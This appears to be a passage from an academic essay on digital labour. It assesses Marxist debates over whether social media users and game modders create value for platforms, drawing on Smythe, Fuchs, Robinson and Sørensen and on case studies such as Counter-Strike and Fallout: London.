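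Fuchs and Sevignani argue that work exists in every society. People work whenever they use tools to make something that meets a human need, and thinking and talking are included. Two hobby gardeners who exchange ideas and then write a book together are working at both stages. Labour is work that people do without owning or controlling the means of doing it or the results. Digital work is therefore the use of digital media to create things such as posts, friendships and communities, and digital labour is the same activity viewed as a source of money for someone else.

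On this account, using Facebook is both at once. A person who posts a photograph satisfies a need to communicate and also helps to produce data and advertising space for Facebook to sell. Users have very little say over the second part. In 2009 Facebook let them vote on some policy changes, but promised to treat a result as binding only if more than 30 per cent of all active users voted. Fuchs and Sevignani answer the objection that nobody forces people to use the site by arguing that staying away can mean isolation, especially for the young. They accept that this pressure is milder than the threat of destitution.

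The distinction explains how an activity can be enjoyable and still be labour, since the enjoyment belongs to the work and the labour depends on who controls the proceeds. It also explains why the mechanic's answer might not count as labour if it appeared on Wikipedia, which sells no advertising. But Fuchs and Sevignani define labour as "necessarily alienated", so anyone who accepts their term has already accepted much of their criticism of Facebook. A reader who thinks users get a fair exchange would reject the definition, which offers no argument against that view.

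### The dispute over breadth

Gandini (2021) argues in *Digital labour* that the term has become an "empty signifier", covering so much that it no longer serves a clear purpose. In his account, it first named a Marxist theory about the unpaid leisure of social media users. Researchers then applied it to Uber drivers, freelancers, couriers and people doing small tasks on Mechanical Turk. Gandini thinks this made the original criticism vaguer and obscured what was new about paid platforms. A social media company sells advertisers access to people at leisure, while Uber arranges the sale of labour itself, sets the terms of an agreed task and uses customers' ratings to control the worker. Gandini would keep the Marxist theory of users and call paid work through platforms "platform labour".

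His history is a little too simple, because the term was broad by the time it became popular. The 2009 conference included a talk on Mechanical Turk, and Fuchs wrote in his chapter for Scholz's collection that digital labour was "in no way limited to unpaid user labor". Fuchs and Sandoval (2014) do agree, in *Digital Workers of the World Unite!*, that the debate first concentrated on social media.

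Gandini's main criticism does not depend on the dates, however, and Jarrett's more careful definition does not fully answer it. In *Mission Impossible?*, Goodwin (2022) points out that almost everything Jarrett finds in digital labour also exists elsewhere. Hospitality workers answer to customer ratings, London's largest traditional minicab firm manages drivers with an app much like Uber's, and freelance journalists have unstable incomes. An Amazon warehouse worker may have more in common with a Walmart warehouse worker than with a programmer in Silicon Valley.

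Casilli makes the best case for a broad term, borrowing the phrase "inconspicuous production" from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman. Lieberman used it in 1970 for the unnoticed chores that every occupation requires, such as the filing a lawyer does besides arguing in court. Casilli applies it to platforms, where it covers the unseen work behind a courier's deliveries, such as repairing the bicycle and messaging customers. People on Mechanical Turk are paid for tasks but not for the time they spend on training and research. People who upload videos or solve reCAPTCHAs are further along the same scale, doing something useful that hardly anyone notices as work.

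For Casilli, the scale matters because when people overlook these contributions, companies can present a service as automatic and avoid paying for part of what it needs. His argument also shows a weakness in Gandini's division between paid and unpaid activity, because one person often does both in the same day. Classifying a Mechanical Turk worker as paid, for example, leaves out the hours spent preparing without pay.

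Visibility is a poor guide to whether something is work. Plenty of unnoticed activity is leisure, and Casilli finds inconspicuous production in "all human activities", which leaves the concept with no limit. His scale is useful for finding the unpaid parts of jobs everyone recognises, but it cannot show that a person without such a job is working. "Digital labour" can still name a field of study if writers specify which activity they mean.

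### Pay, direction and knowledge

Three tests help to separate these activities. The first is whether the person receives money for the activity, as a wage, a fee or a share of revenue. The second is whether a company directs it by assigning tasks, setting conditions and checking the results. Designing an attractive website doesn't count as direction, because every visitor would then count as directed. The third is whether the person knows that a company gets something of economic use from the activity.

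An Uber driver meets all three. Professional content creation varies more. Ross describes a filmmaker who in 2009 was paid $20 a video by Demand Media, a company that published cheap instructional material. An algorithm chose the company's topics by estimating what people would search for and what advertisers would pay. The *Huffington Post* bloggers had freedom but no pay, and Ross observes that creative workers often had to choose between that and paid drudgery.

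| Person | Receives pay? | Company directs the activity? | Knows it is productive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum poster | No | Hardly, beyond general rules | Partly |
| Volunteer moderator | No | To some extent | Usually |
| Paid annotator | Yes, often little | Yes, closely | Yes, but may not know the purpose |
| Video creator with advertising income | Yes, a share of revenue | Indirectly | Yes |
| Person who only scrolls | No | No | Often not |

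People can understand one use of their contribution without knowing about another. A bicycle mechanic who answered a question on a forum in 2014 knew that the answer was useful and could see the advertisements beside it, but could hardly have known that an AI company would want it ten years later.

Moderators differ in how much direction they receive. AOL's chat hosts had time cards, while volunteers who moderate a Reddit board can choose when to do it but have to enforce the company's rules as well as the board's own. Moderation is the unpaid activity closest to a job, and a change in the company's demands could affect whether it counts as one.

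Annotators are paid to label data or compare a model's answers, and they follow detailed instructions. Yet, as Ross notes, companies often tell people who do such small tasks nothing about the final product. Everybody still recognises this as work, so users' ignorance of the purpose cannot show that they are not working. Their ignorance is more relevant to whether they have properly agreed to what the company does.

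A video creator is more like a small business than an employee. Creators choose their own subjects, but the platform decides who qualifies for advertising income, and its recommendation software affects how many people watch. Casilli points out that only a select group of creators earn money this way, while nearly everyone else uploads videos for nothing. If two people put the same effort into similar videos and only one earns an income, it would be odd to say that only that person had worked.

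Someone who only scrolls is not paid and follows nobody's instructions. Ross says that most users do not know how platforms profit from them, but he cites no survey, and many of Scholz's students did feel used. Even a user who knew how platforms profit would not resemble an employee. If scrolling is labour, it is only because of what it produces, so the argument depends on whether users create the value of the attention and data that platforms sell, as Smythe and Fuchs maintain.

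## Do users create economic value for platforms?

Smythe developed his argument about television and newspapers, whose audiences mostly just watched or read. Marxists of his time usually studied the media as a source of ideology, meaning beliefs that help keep a social system in place. Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, asked instead what media companies funded by advertising sell.

### Smythe and the audience commodity

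Smythe argued that commercial media sell audiences. An advertiser buys the attention of a predictable number of people, of a known age, sex and income, at a particular time. Research companies such as A.C. Nielsen check that the right audience turned up. Smythe compared programmes to the free lunch that saloons once put out for drinkers. Programmes bring people in, hold their attention and put them in the mood for the advertisements.

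*Dallas Smythe Today* (Fuchs, 2012) traces the idea to a 1951 article in which Smythe denied that broadcasts were free. A sponsor pays to make the programme, and the audience pays again by buying the sponsor's products.

In 1977 Smythe added the claim that audiences work. They learn to want particular brands and spend their income on them, which completes the selling that the manufacturer began. They also rest and look after themselves, which restores the capacity to work that they sell to employers. Smythe concluded that "all non-sleeping time of most of the population is work time", and in 1981 he extended this to all 24 hours.

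Few people would dispute that commercial television sells audiences, since stations charge more for bigger or richer ones. But people whose attention is sold are not necessarily working. A billboard company sells the attention of passing motorists, who are not working for it in any ordinary sense. Smythe was also unclear about who makes the audience commodity. He named media companies as its main producers and described audience members as the most important resource those companies use. On this account, viewers worked for the advertiser but not obviously for the television station.

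The British media scholar Graham Murdock replied the following year in *Blindspots About Western Marxism* (1978). He agreed that Marxists had neglected the economics of the media, but thought Smythe had treated North America as a model for everywhere else. In Europe the state played a much larger part in broadcasting, and people were still fighting over who should control it. Film studios, record companies and publishers of comics and novels earned most of their money from the public and very little from advertisers. Murdock thought a theory of the media had to explain the ideas these companies spread as well as the audiences that other companies sold. He also thought Smythe's account left too little room for conflict between owners, staff and audiences.

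His point about funding still matters. A subscription site without advertisements doesn't sell its users' attention. Even at Reddit, the audience commodity can explain the advertising revenue but not the revenue from licensing old posts.

### Watching as surplus labour

In the 1980s Sut Jhally and Bill Livant tried to make Smythe's theory more exact. In *Watching as Working*, they objected that Smythe had included the audience's shopping in his account, even though a television network has no control over what people buy. The network controls and sells the time they spend watching. Jhally and Livant also argued that viewers help to produce this time, because a network cannot sell an hour in which nobody watches.

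Their example is a half-hour comedy that costs the network $400,000. The programme lasts 24 minutes and leaves six minutes for twelve advertisements, which the network sells for $100,000 each. The first four advertisements pay for the programme. Jhally and Livant call the time spent watching them necessary watching time, because it covers the cost of getting people to watch at all. The other eight bring in $800,000, and the time spent watching these is surplus:

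surplus watching time ÷ necessary watching time = 8 ÷ 4 = 200%

If the network cuts the programme to 23 minutes and adds two more advertisements, the ratio rises to 10 ÷ 4, or 250 per cent. Marx's mill owner could get a similar result by lengthening the spinner's day without raising the wage.

The example explains why networks want longer advertising breaks, but it relies on treating the programme as a wage. Unlike the spinner's three shillings, a programme cannot buy food, so the viewer needs an income from somewhere else. The ratio also depends on prices rather than on what viewers do. If the network attracted wealthier viewers and doubled its prices, two advertisements would cover the programme and ten would be surplus, even though each person watched the same amount as before.

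Göran Bolin, another media scholar, questioned whether viewers produce the commodity at all. Advertisers bought an estimate of the audience, which ratings companies produced from samples, so Bolin concluded that the statisticians were doing the work. Eileen Meehan had already shown that ratings companies preferred to measure people who were likely to spend money, so some viewers barely figured in the ratings. In *Dallas Smythe Today*, Fuchs accepts that ratings help to set the price of an audience but thinks Bolin goes too far. Bolin's objection is weaker against social media, where the company records what each user does and relies less on samples, although engineers still had to write the software that makes those records.

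### Fuchs's argument

Fuchs applied Smythe's idea to platforms such as Facebook, whose users write and upload things as well as looking at them. His argument has five steps:

1. The value of a commodity comes from the labour time needed to make it.
2. An advertising platform sells a commodity, namely space for advertisements aimed at particular users. Fuchs calls it the "internet prosumer commodity", "prosumer" being a blend of producer and consumer.
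3. Users help to make this commodity. Their posts and clicks supply the data for targeting, and their presence means that somebody sees the advertisements.
4. Anyone who does part of the work of making a commodity for a capitalist company is a productive worker, with or without a wage.
5. Users receive no wage, so all the time they spend on the platform is surplus labour.

Fuchs thinks that users and the company's employees both create value, and that platforms exploit users whether or not the advertising space sells. A shoe factory has taken its workers' labour even if it cannot sell the shoes, and in his view Facebook has likewise taken its users' time before any advertiser pays.

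Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. It relies on a remark about the "collective labourer" that Marx immediately qualified, and its scope is hard to limit. Fuchs himself extends it to housework, care and education, and concludes that "life has become a factory".

Fuchs (2015) makes his best argument for counting users as workers in *Against Divisiveness*, where he imagines a strike. If Facebook's employees stopped work, the company could not add features but could still sell advertisements through its automated system. If its 1.19 billion monthly users stopped, there would be no new data and nobody to click on anything. This shows that Facebook depends on its users, but not that they are its workers. A supermarket would also close if its customers stayed away, and that does not make shopping a form of retail work.

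Fuchs also compares users to transport workers, whom Marx counted as productive even though they handle goods that others made. He argues that users and employees together carry the advertiser's promises to potential customers. But a user reading an advertisement is one of those customers, and so is more like the person receiving the goods than the worker transporting them.

He also has a political reason for not calling users unproductive. The Soviet Union's national accounts counted mining and heavy industry as productive but left out health care, teaching and housework. Wages were lower in the "unproductive" sectors, where many women worked. This is a good reason to be careful about how governments use the label, but it does not show that Facebook users produce surplus value. A category can accurately describe where profits come from and still be harmful when governments use it to set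 wages.

### Hours and dollars

Fuchs tried to estimate how much value users created. According to Facebook's filing for its stock market flotation, people spent 10.5 billion minutes a day on the site in January 2011. He assumed the same rate for the whole year and took 1,800 hours as a full-time working year:

10.5 billion minutes × 365 = 3,832.5 billion minutes = 63.875 billion hours

63.875 billion hours ÷ 1,800 hours = about 35.5 million full-time jobs

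Fuchs also mistakenly prints totals of "64.99 billion" hours and "35 billion" full-time equivalents. Thirty-five billion jobs would have required about five times the world's population. His corrected estimate still implies the equivalent of more than 10,000 full-time users for each of the roughly 3,500 employees Facebook had in May 2012.

The arithmetic is sound, but it measures time on the site, which even in Marx's theory is not the same as value. Marx counted only the time a task normally requires, as with the hand-loom weavers, while Fuchs counts every minute equally, whether someone is writing a long post, idly looking at photographs or away from the screen. If Facebook became able to infer people's interests from half as many clicks, users might spend as long on the site as before, but the labour needed for the same data would fall.

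Arvidsson and Colleoni, in *Value in informational capitalism and on the internet*, reject the idea of measuring value in hours. They argue that the time people spend on a platform has little to do with what the company is worth. To show how far Fuchs had exaggerated, they divided Facebook's 2010 profit by its number of users:

$355 million ÷ 500 million users = about $0.70 per user for the year

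That, they thought, was hardly an infinite rate of exploitation.

The two calculations are compatible because one measures hours and the other measures dollars. A user could spend 90 hours a year on Facebook and add 70 cents to its profit. Fuchs replied that Marx never expected values and prices to match for any particular product. But Fuchs would still need a theory of how values become prices to convert his hours into money, and the hours cannot be calculated from Arvidsson and Colleoni's profit figures.

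"Infinite" also means less than it seems to. The rate is strictly undefined when there are no paid hours to divide by, and Fuchs means that it grows without limit as the wage approaches zero. It is the same for someone who uses Facebook for one minute a year as for someone who uses it for six hours a day, so it does not measure how badly either is treated or how much the company earns from them. Fuchs explains that "infinite" means "no wages are paid", which is the clearer wording.

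In 2015 he calculated a finite rate by including Facebook's employees. He estimated that in 2012 users spent 98.8 billion hours on the platform and employees worked about 9.9 million hours. Salaries came to roughly 11 per cent of revenue, so he treated 11 per cent of the employees' hours as paid and the rest as surplus. He then divided all the unpaid hours, users' and employees' alike, by the paid hours and got a rate of 90,973, or about nine million per cent.

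This method differs from that of Marx, who counted half the spinner's day as paid although the wage was only a tenth of the yarn's value, most of which came from materials. Fuchs also left out $1.57 billion of share-based compensation, which he describes as a payment to shareholders, though companies normally use the term for shares they give to staff as part of their pay. If all of it went to staff, they would have received about 42 per cent of revenue.

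Correcting these problems would lower the result but would not settle the argument. Removing only the users' hours from Fuchs's calculation reduces the rate from 90,973 to about 8. Nearly all of the exploitation he calculates therefore depends on the assumption that using Facebook is productive labour, which his critics deny.

Arvidsson and Colleoni's figure of 70 cents also has problems. By the same calculation, a platform that made a loss would exploit nobody, even if it had millions of unpaid contributors. The figure reflects a young company's profits in a single year. Reddit's net income from July to September 2026 was about $2.18 per daily user, although dividing by all visitors would give a lower figure. As Fuchs says, people use many platforms, so one site's profit per user understates what companies together gain from each person.

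Arvidsson and Colleoni propose that value comes from the ability to create and maintain emotional ties rather than from labour time, and that social media companies turn it into money mainly on the stock market. Investors pay for a company's reputation and for the attachment people feel to it. This helps explain why a platform's shares can be worth far more than its current profits suggest, but a high share price may also be a mistake. Robinson points out in *With a Different Marx* that many well-loved brands have gone out of business, and that valuations based only on sentiment tend to end in a crash.

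### Are only employees productive?

In *Revisiting Marx's value theory*, Edward Comor (2015) thinks both sides have misread Marx. He argues that value in a capitalist economy depends on people selling their capacity to work for a wage. Human activity in general is too varied to measure, and the wage gives employers a way to measure and compare it. On this view, Facebook's engineers and analysts produce surplus value, but its users do not, however useful their posts are.

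Comor's most effective evidence is a joke in Marx's manuscripts that locks would never have become so good without thieves, nor banknotes without forgers. If everyone who stimulates production were a productive worker, burglars would be productive workers in the lock industry. Facebook's users clearly do more for Facebook than burglars do for locksmiths, but the example shows that Marx did not think contributing to production was enough to make someone a productive worker.

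Comor also worries that the concept of exploited labour is too broad. If it includes all activity that helps capitalism to continue, the term no longer distinguishes one kind of activity from another, and Fuchs has trouble naming anyone except capitalists who is not exploited. Employers have to pay workers enough to live on, or there would soon be no workers, but Facebook's users carry on without pay because they have other incomes. This suggests that Facebook's relationship with its users is quite different from an employer's relationship with its workers.

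Unpaid interns are the main problem for this view. Suppose an advertising agency has two people writing slogans and pays only one of them. It would be odd to say that only the paid writer adds to the agency's profits, or that the intern would start creating value if paid a pound a day. In *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*, a survey of the dispute, Søren Bøgh Sørensen uses unwaged internships to argue that people create value by taking part in capitalist production, whether or not they receive a wage.

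The example defeats a strict wage test, but it gives little support for including Facebook's users. The agency tells the intern what to write and when to finish it. AOL's chat hosts worked under similar control, with shifts and time cards, but someone posting holiday photographs does not. A critic can therefore give up the wage test and still exclude most users by asking whether the company controls the work.

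### Is advertising profit a share of somebody else's?

Robinson's test draws on Marx's comparison of the poet John Milton with a hack in Leipzig. Milton wrote *Paradise Lost* because it was in his nature and later sold it for £5, while the hack wrote books to a publisher's orders. Marx counted only the hack as a productive worker. Most people on Facebook resemble Milton, since the company cannot tell them what to write or how long to stay, and it cannot stop them from leaving, as MySpace's users did.

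Robinson's larger argument is about advertising. In the later volumes of *Capital*, Marx described a circuit in which a company buys materials and labour, makes something, and sells it for more than it spent. In his account, only production creates value. Selling turns that value into money, and the company pays for the selling out of what its workers have already produced.

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer's workers produce £1 million of surplus value in a year, and the manufacturer spends £100,000 on Facebook advertisements. According to Robinson, that £100,000 comes out of the £1 million. The manufacturer gives it up because advertising helps to sell the bicycles sooner, so the money can go into making more. Facebook gains £100,000, but the payment adds no value to the economy as a whole. Facebook's knowledge of its users, which Robinson compares to market research, makes the advertisements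 more efficient. John Michael Roberts similarly argues that unpaid users help companies profit from surplus value produced elsewhere, but do not add to it themselves.

This account fits well with how platforms earn their money. Advertising supplied about 95 per cent of Google's revenue and 85 per cent of Facebook's in 2012. The account also explains why more time online does not necessarily bring in more money. If people doubled their time on Facebook while advertisers kept the same budgets, the company would have more space to sell but would probably get less for each advertisement.

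Robinson distinguishes the data that software records as people use a site from the things they deliberately write or upload. He does not regard the recorded data as the product of users' labour. A platform's terms of service give it rights over what users write or upload, and it can use that material to attract readers or sell it as a commodity. Robinson calls this direct appropriation, meaning that the company takes something people made independently instead of exploiting them while they make it. The bicycle mechanic's forum answer fits this description better than it fits Fuchs's theory or Comor's.

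It is hard to tell where production stops and selling starts. Sørensen borrows Alexis Moraitis and Jack Copley's example of a supermarket cashier. If the supermarket employs the cashier, the cashier is part of the cost of selling and therefore unproductive in Marx's sense. If an agency employs the same cashier and sells the service to the supermarket, the cashier becomes productive, because the agency now has a commodity to sell. Facebook similarly sells advertising space to other companies. If that space is a commodity, the people who help to make it may be productive too.

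Robinson would answer that selling remains the same job when it is handed to a specialist. No fact about Facebook's business seems able to settle the disagreement. For example, both sides expect Facebook's income to fall when bicycle manufacturers have a bad year, since that would hurt any supplier, whether or not it produced value.

### Does information have any value?

Jakob Rigi and Robert Prey, whose position Sørensen also reviews, conclude that digital information has no value in Marx's sense, no matter how long somebody worked on the original. In Marx's theory, the value of a thing depends on the labour it would now take to produce it, and copying a digital file takes almost none. A company can still charge for the information, just as a landowner can charge for land that nobody made.

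If this is right, Fuchs's 63.9 billion hours went into something worthless in his own terms. It would also mean that a programmer who spends a year writing software for sale has created no value, which is hard to accept. Bryan Parkhurst objects that the right sum is the cost of each copy multiplied by the number of copies. Suppose that a program takes 1,000 hours to write and the company sells 1,000 copies. Each copy then stands for an hour of labour, so the original work still counts even though the last copy was easy to make. Parkhurst adds that Rigi and Prey imagine a world without intellectual property rights, whereas in practice people who want the program usually have to pay for it.

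Their argument also fits some of the things platforms sell better than others. A forum can sell the same archive of posts to several AI companies. But an advertising slot that reaches a particular cyclist at nine o'clock this evening exists only once, because the advertiser wants the cyclist's attention, which can't be copied.

### Are platforms landlords?

According to Sørensen, who disagrees with them, most recent writers prefer to describe platform profits as rent, though they mean different things by it. Paško Bilić and colleagues, like Robinson and Roberts, trace the money to the companies that advertise. Writers in the autonomist tradition, such as Tim Christiaens, trace it to the co-operation of ordinary people, who create knowledge and culture without a company's help, and platforms then charge for access to it. Ursula Huws, who studies digital work, compares targeted advertising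 to renting out a billboard.

The comparison with Marx's landowner is attractive because it explains how a platform can profit from what people do without employing them, and why its profits may depend more on its market position than on the hours its users put in. If two social networks had equally busy users, the one that was harder to leave could show them more advertisements before they left.

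Unlike Marx's idle landowner, platforms employ thousands of people to change what happens on their sites. Armin Beverungen, Steffen Böhm and Chris Land argue that Facebook's engineers were in effect managing users when they designed the "Like" button, because it steered users towards behaviour that produces saleable data. This is more than collecting rent, but "managing" overstates it, because Facebook can't discipline users who don't press the button.

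Explanations based on rent and labour can partly overlap. Marx's landowner also profited from tenants' improvements, and Jhally and Livant described advertisers' payments as a kind of rent while insisting that viewers produced value. Calling Facebook a landlord describes how it gets paid but leaves open how much value its users add.

### Sørensen's defence of users

Sørensen tries to defend the claim that users create value without extending it, as Fuchs does, to nearly everything people do. He draws on value-form theory, a reading of Marx that puts more weight on exchange. On this reading, a company sets people to work expecting to sell the result, and their labour counts as producing value only if the result is sold. The amount of value still depends on the labour time that production normally requires.

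Sørensen argues that advertising space can be a commodity, since Marx wrote that a commodity need not be a physical object. Platforms use labour to make the space more attractive to advertisers and then sell it for profit, as capitalist producers do with other commodities. Targeting distinguishes this space from a billboard, and it depends on data that users generate. Platforms also shape how users generate that data, by owning the places where they talk and designing what they can do there. Sørensen concludes that users' activity can plausibly count as productive labour.

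Under Sørensen's theory, unlike Fuchs's, labour creates value only if it helps produce something for sale. Cooking for friends therefore creates none. The mechanic's forum answer may create some if it helps the forum sell advertising, but the same answer on a charity's website would not. Sørensen also separates value from exploitation. If the advertising space goes unsold, users have produced no value, but the company may still have exploited them by taking the product of their labour for its own use.

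If labour becomes value only through exchange, the time users spend on a platform does not show how much value they create, so Sørensen has to give up anything like Fuchs's estimate of 63.9 billion hours. He offers no other way of dividing the credit between users, engineers and data analysts.

A more serious weakness is that Sørensen moves from saying that targeting depends on users' data to saying that users labour to produce it. A supermarket may sell food manufacturers information about what its loyalty card holders buy. The information depends on people shopping, and the card encourages them to shop there, but it would be strange to call their shopping labour. Sørensen replies to similar objections that data does not occur naturally and that somebody's activity has to produce it. That is true, but not all activity is labour. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that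 "labour" may not be the right word for what users do.

His argument fits people who write posts or moderate discussions better. They make something that would be useful even if no software tracked them, and the platform can put advertisements beside it. For people who only scroll, Robinson's account is more convincing, because it is mostly the company's software that turns their behaviour into data.

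### The argument without Marx

Much of this dispute depends on Marx's theory of value. Robinson and Sørensen agree that advertisers pay platforms, that users supply data and attention, and that platforms make a profit. They disagree about whether the profit is newly created value or a share of value from elsewhere, and that question makes sense only if value is something other than price. Mainstream economists do not treat value as a separate stock that can be created or transferred, nor do they use Marx's rate of exploitation or his distinction between productive and unproductive labour. To them, an advertisement may be worth something in itself if it helps a cyclist find the right bicycle, but perhaps not if it only takes a customer from a rival.

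Smythe's observation that commercial media sell audiences does not rely on Marx, and neither does Murdock's reply that much depends on how a company is funded. The rent view also has a version in mainstream economics, where rent means income above what a supplier would need to stay in business. Economists can look for it by asking how easily users could leave a platform and how easily a competitor could replace it. Competition authorities ask similar questions. Robinson notes that by 2013 critics had referred Google to the authorities in both the United States and the European Union, partly for allegedly using its dominance in search to favour its own services.

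Fuchs's imaginary strike also still holds as a point about bargaining power. Facebook would lose its whole advertising business if everyone left but almost nothing if one user did, so it is hard for any one user to ask for money. Arvidsson and Colleoni's 70 cents measures neither loss, because it is Facebook's profit divided by its number of users. To estimate what users contribute, an economist would compare the company's income with and without them, and also count the free service they receive in return.

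Users can also look more productive under the economists' meaning of "value". If the mechanic's answer saves another cyclist a trip to the repair shop, an economist would say it created value, even if the forum never sells an advertisement. On Sørensen's reading of Marx, the answer creates no value until the forum has something to sell.

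## Playbour, or play that yields a saleable product

The dispute over whether users create value is mostly about advertising. Video games are a more direct case because some players make things that a company can sell. Kücklich introduced the word "playbour" for this kind of play in *Precarious Playbour* (2005), a paper on modding. Modders alter a commercial game and share the altered version, or "mod", with other players.

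### Counter-Strike

Players were changing games by 1983, when *Castle Smurfenstein* replaced the Nazis of *Castle Wolfenstein* with Smurfs. Modding became common in the 1990s with *Doom*, a shooting game from the American company id Software. Fans made new levels for *Doom* and gave them away, but players needed the original game to use them. id noticed that this was good for sales and included level editors with its later games.

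In 1998 another American company, Valve, released *Half-Life*, a single-player shooting game. The following year a student named Minh Le and some of his friends released *Counter-Strike*, a mod that turned *Half-Life* into an online contest between two teams. It was free to anyone who owned *Half-Life*, and it soon became the most popular online game in the world. Le sold it to Valve for an undisclosed sum and took a job there. Valve then released *Counter-Strike* as a separate product, which had sold 1.5 million copies by the end of 2003, according to Kücklich.

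Kücklich argues that Valve benefited in five ways. It acquired a famous brand without paying to build one, in an industry where marketing was often among the largest costs. Mods also helped keep *Half-Life* selling at full price after more than five years, in a bundle that included *Counter-Strike*, when most games stayed on sale for about six months. Fans ran hundreds of websites about the two games, which kept customers loyal to the company. Modders tested ideas that publishers thought too risky, and after *Counter-Strike*'s team combat succeeded, dozens of similar games followed. Finally, modding trained programmers and artists whom the industry could hire without having paid for their education.

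Kücklich admits that nobody can put a price on these benefits. The figure of 1.5 million copies does not measure them either, because it counts sales of a game that Valve had already bought from its maker. The number of people who bought *Half-Life* to play *Counter-Strike* for free would be a better measure of the unpaid contribution, but Kücklich has no figure for that.

The licence for Valve's modding tools allowed modders to use them only to make mods, which they could give only to owners of *Half-Life*, without charge. If a mod led to a legal claim against Valve, the modder had to cover the company's losses. Valve did not promise to buy or promote any mods. Kücklich points out that *Half-Life* was itself built on the software engine that id had written for its game *Quake*. Valve had paid id for a licence that let it sell the result, whereas modders using Valve's free tools could not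 sell their mods.

He concludes that Valve in effect owned every mod. The terms he quotes do not establish that, and Valve would hardly have bought *Counter-Strike* if it had already owned it. But Le could not sell the mod to the public, so Valve was almost the only possible buyer, which must have weakened his position in negotiating the price.

Other publishers did claim ownership of whatever players made with their tools. One of nine modders who spoke to a researcher for the European Journalism Observatory thought they did this partly to protect modders, who might otherwise be sued by someone whose computer their mod had ruined. Valve's licence gave modders neither that protection nor the right to sell their mods.

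### The case for a new word

Kücklich thought companies profited because people called modding play. In his view, the success of Linux had led people to see open source programming as a respectable, if eccentric, form of work, while they still associated modding with idleness and escapism. A company that benefits from unpaid modders has no reason to correct that impression, which Kücklich called the basis of an exploitative relationship.

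He also tried to show that modding fits none of the usual categories. In his view, modders do not own what they make, and neither do employees, but employees get a wage. Freelancers, like modders, bear the loss when a project fails, but they can sell a successful one. Many modders enjoy belonging to a community, as volunteers do, but volunteers usually give their time to charities rather than to a profitable industry. Hobbies such as knitting and gardening have always yielded products, but Kücklich thinks few of these reached the market, whereas a digital file costs almost nothing to copy and can reach millions of people. He used Terranova's phrase "enjoyed and exploited" to describe modding, and concluded that playbour "can only be understood on its own terms".

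This describes modders' awkward legal position well, but it is weaker as an argument for a new category. America Online's chat hosts also gave their time to a profitable company. A modder with the right to sell would be much like a freelancer starting out, so the licence may be more unusual than the activity.

Kücklich also hoped that if modders saw their hobby as labour, they might organise and demand rights over their creations. He thought they had more power than they realised, since they could reach a huge audience without a marketing budget, but disagreed too much among themselves to use it. One modder he quotes said the whole point was to be free of companies, while another said that every modder secretly wanted recognition from them. Kücklich took encouragement from the online world *Second Life*, whose owner had agreed in 2003 that users should own what they made there.

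### Lund's critique

Arwid Lund, a Swedish information scientist, thinks the word itself misleads people. Lund, in *Playing, Gaming, Working and Labouring* (2014), sets out four kinds of activity according to why people do them and whether anyone measures the outcome:

| | Mainly for its own sake | Mainly for the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Not measured** | Playing | Working |
| **Measured** | Gaming | Labouring |

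Lund distinguishes playing, gaming, working and labouring. Children who make up a story together are playing, and they can change the rules whenever they like. Once they keep score, they are gaming. Someone who bakes bread for the household is working, because the point is to have bread. A baker in a commercial bakery is labouring, because the bread has to sell at a price that competitors also influence. The last two categories follow Fuchs and Sevignani's distinction between work and labour.

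In this scheme, play and labour are opposites. Players can renegotiate what they are doing at any moment, while labour has to meet the market's standards. Lund calls playbour an "ideological concept" because it suggests that capitalism has already joined the two into something better than either. The games industry gives the same impression when it presents jobs in game development as endless fun.

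Kücklich would probably have agreed about the industry. He used "playbour" to expose modders' unpaid labour, so Lund's objection applies mainly to people who use the word as a compliment. But even a critic's use of the word can blur important distinctions, which Lund's table makes clearer. Of three players who upload similar files, one who fixes an irritating fault in a game is working, in Lund's sense, one who makes a mod to climb a website's rankings is partly gaming, and one who makes it to impress an employer is close to labouring.

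Lund (2013) wrote that playbour contains a "potential, but not necessary, class conflict" between players and companies, and placed commercial crowdsourcing close to unpaid labour. According to Fuchs and Fisher in *Value and Labour in the Digital Age*, he later argued that workers could turn the promise of playbour into a demand for real freedom and open access to what people create together.

### What modders want and what they get

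Most of the evidence about modders' motives comes from small groups. Postigo's *Modding to the big leagues* examined an informal 2005 survey in which the website ModDB asked its members why they would work hard on a mod for a year or two. Most of the 36 people who replied saw a job in the industry as a bonus, and they disagreed about how likely modding was to lead to one. They talked more about community, creativity and love of games. In a second survey, 15 of 22 people who worked in the industry said they had been modders first. That shows modding was a common way in, but because the survey covered only people already in the industry, it can't show how many modders tried and failed.

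Hong (2013), in *Game Modding, Prosumerism and Neoliberal Labor Practices*, interviewed 26 modders. Only a few were determined to enter the industry; most were undecided, and all of them mentioned creativity. Yet many treated modding like a job. One worked on his mod during four hours of commuting and two hours at home every weekday, and his first mod still took almost a year. Others wrote daily blog posts, made trailers or answered strangers' questions every half hour so that people would notice a link to their work, and one complained of needing "a whole advertising team".

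Hong blames the industry for much of this. A careers magazine told one reader that an unfinished mod might look worse than no mod at all. An analyst quoted by Hong estimated that only one in ten self-taught modders who finished a mod got a job. If the estimate is roughly right, companies benefit from ten finished mods for each modder they hire. But Hong is too quick to treat the modders' talk of creativity as something they absorbed from the industry, since people built model railways with the same devotion and no prospect of a job.

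Some modders do get paid. In 2002 Valve announced that teams could pay $995, plus a royalty, for a licence to distribute their mods through its online shop, Steam. It later turned the mods *Dota* and *Garry's Mod* into commercial products, as it had with *Counter-Strike*. Valve chose mods that were already popular with players.

A recent example is *Fallout: London*, a free 2024 mod that moves the American game *Fallout 4* to a ruined London. *Video game modifications as an extension of Jameson's postmodernism* (Cerafica, 2026) examines the mod. People downloaded it more than a million times in about three months, and some players bought *Fallout 4* a second time to get a version that was easier to use with the mod. The company that runs the shop where they bought it credited both the mod and the *Fallout* television series with increasing sales, so the mod's share of the increase is unknown.

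Bethesda, which makes *Fallout 4*, had never publicly acknowledged the mod when Cerafica was writing. It updated the game shortly before the mod's planned release without consulting the team, which had to delay the release and work around the changes. Bethesda also offered jobs to several team members. The project's leader turned his down, and the team set up its own studio to make an original game. Cerafica concludes that the modders escaped exploitation to some degree by using their reputation for themselves. That seems fair, but the largest modding site has more than 68,000 mods for *Fallout 4*, and Cerafica regards this team as an exception. Independent studios often struggle for money, so the team's members may still face insecurity, though of a different kind.

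Goggin's *Playbour, farming and labour* compares modding with the repetitive jobs that people in Mexico and China do inside games for very low wages. The comparison is useful because it shows why activities in games should not all be treated as the same. People who depend on these wages can't stop when they lose interest, the way a modder can.

### The ESP Game

Modders know they are making something, but in 2003 Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a game whose players made something useful just by playing it.

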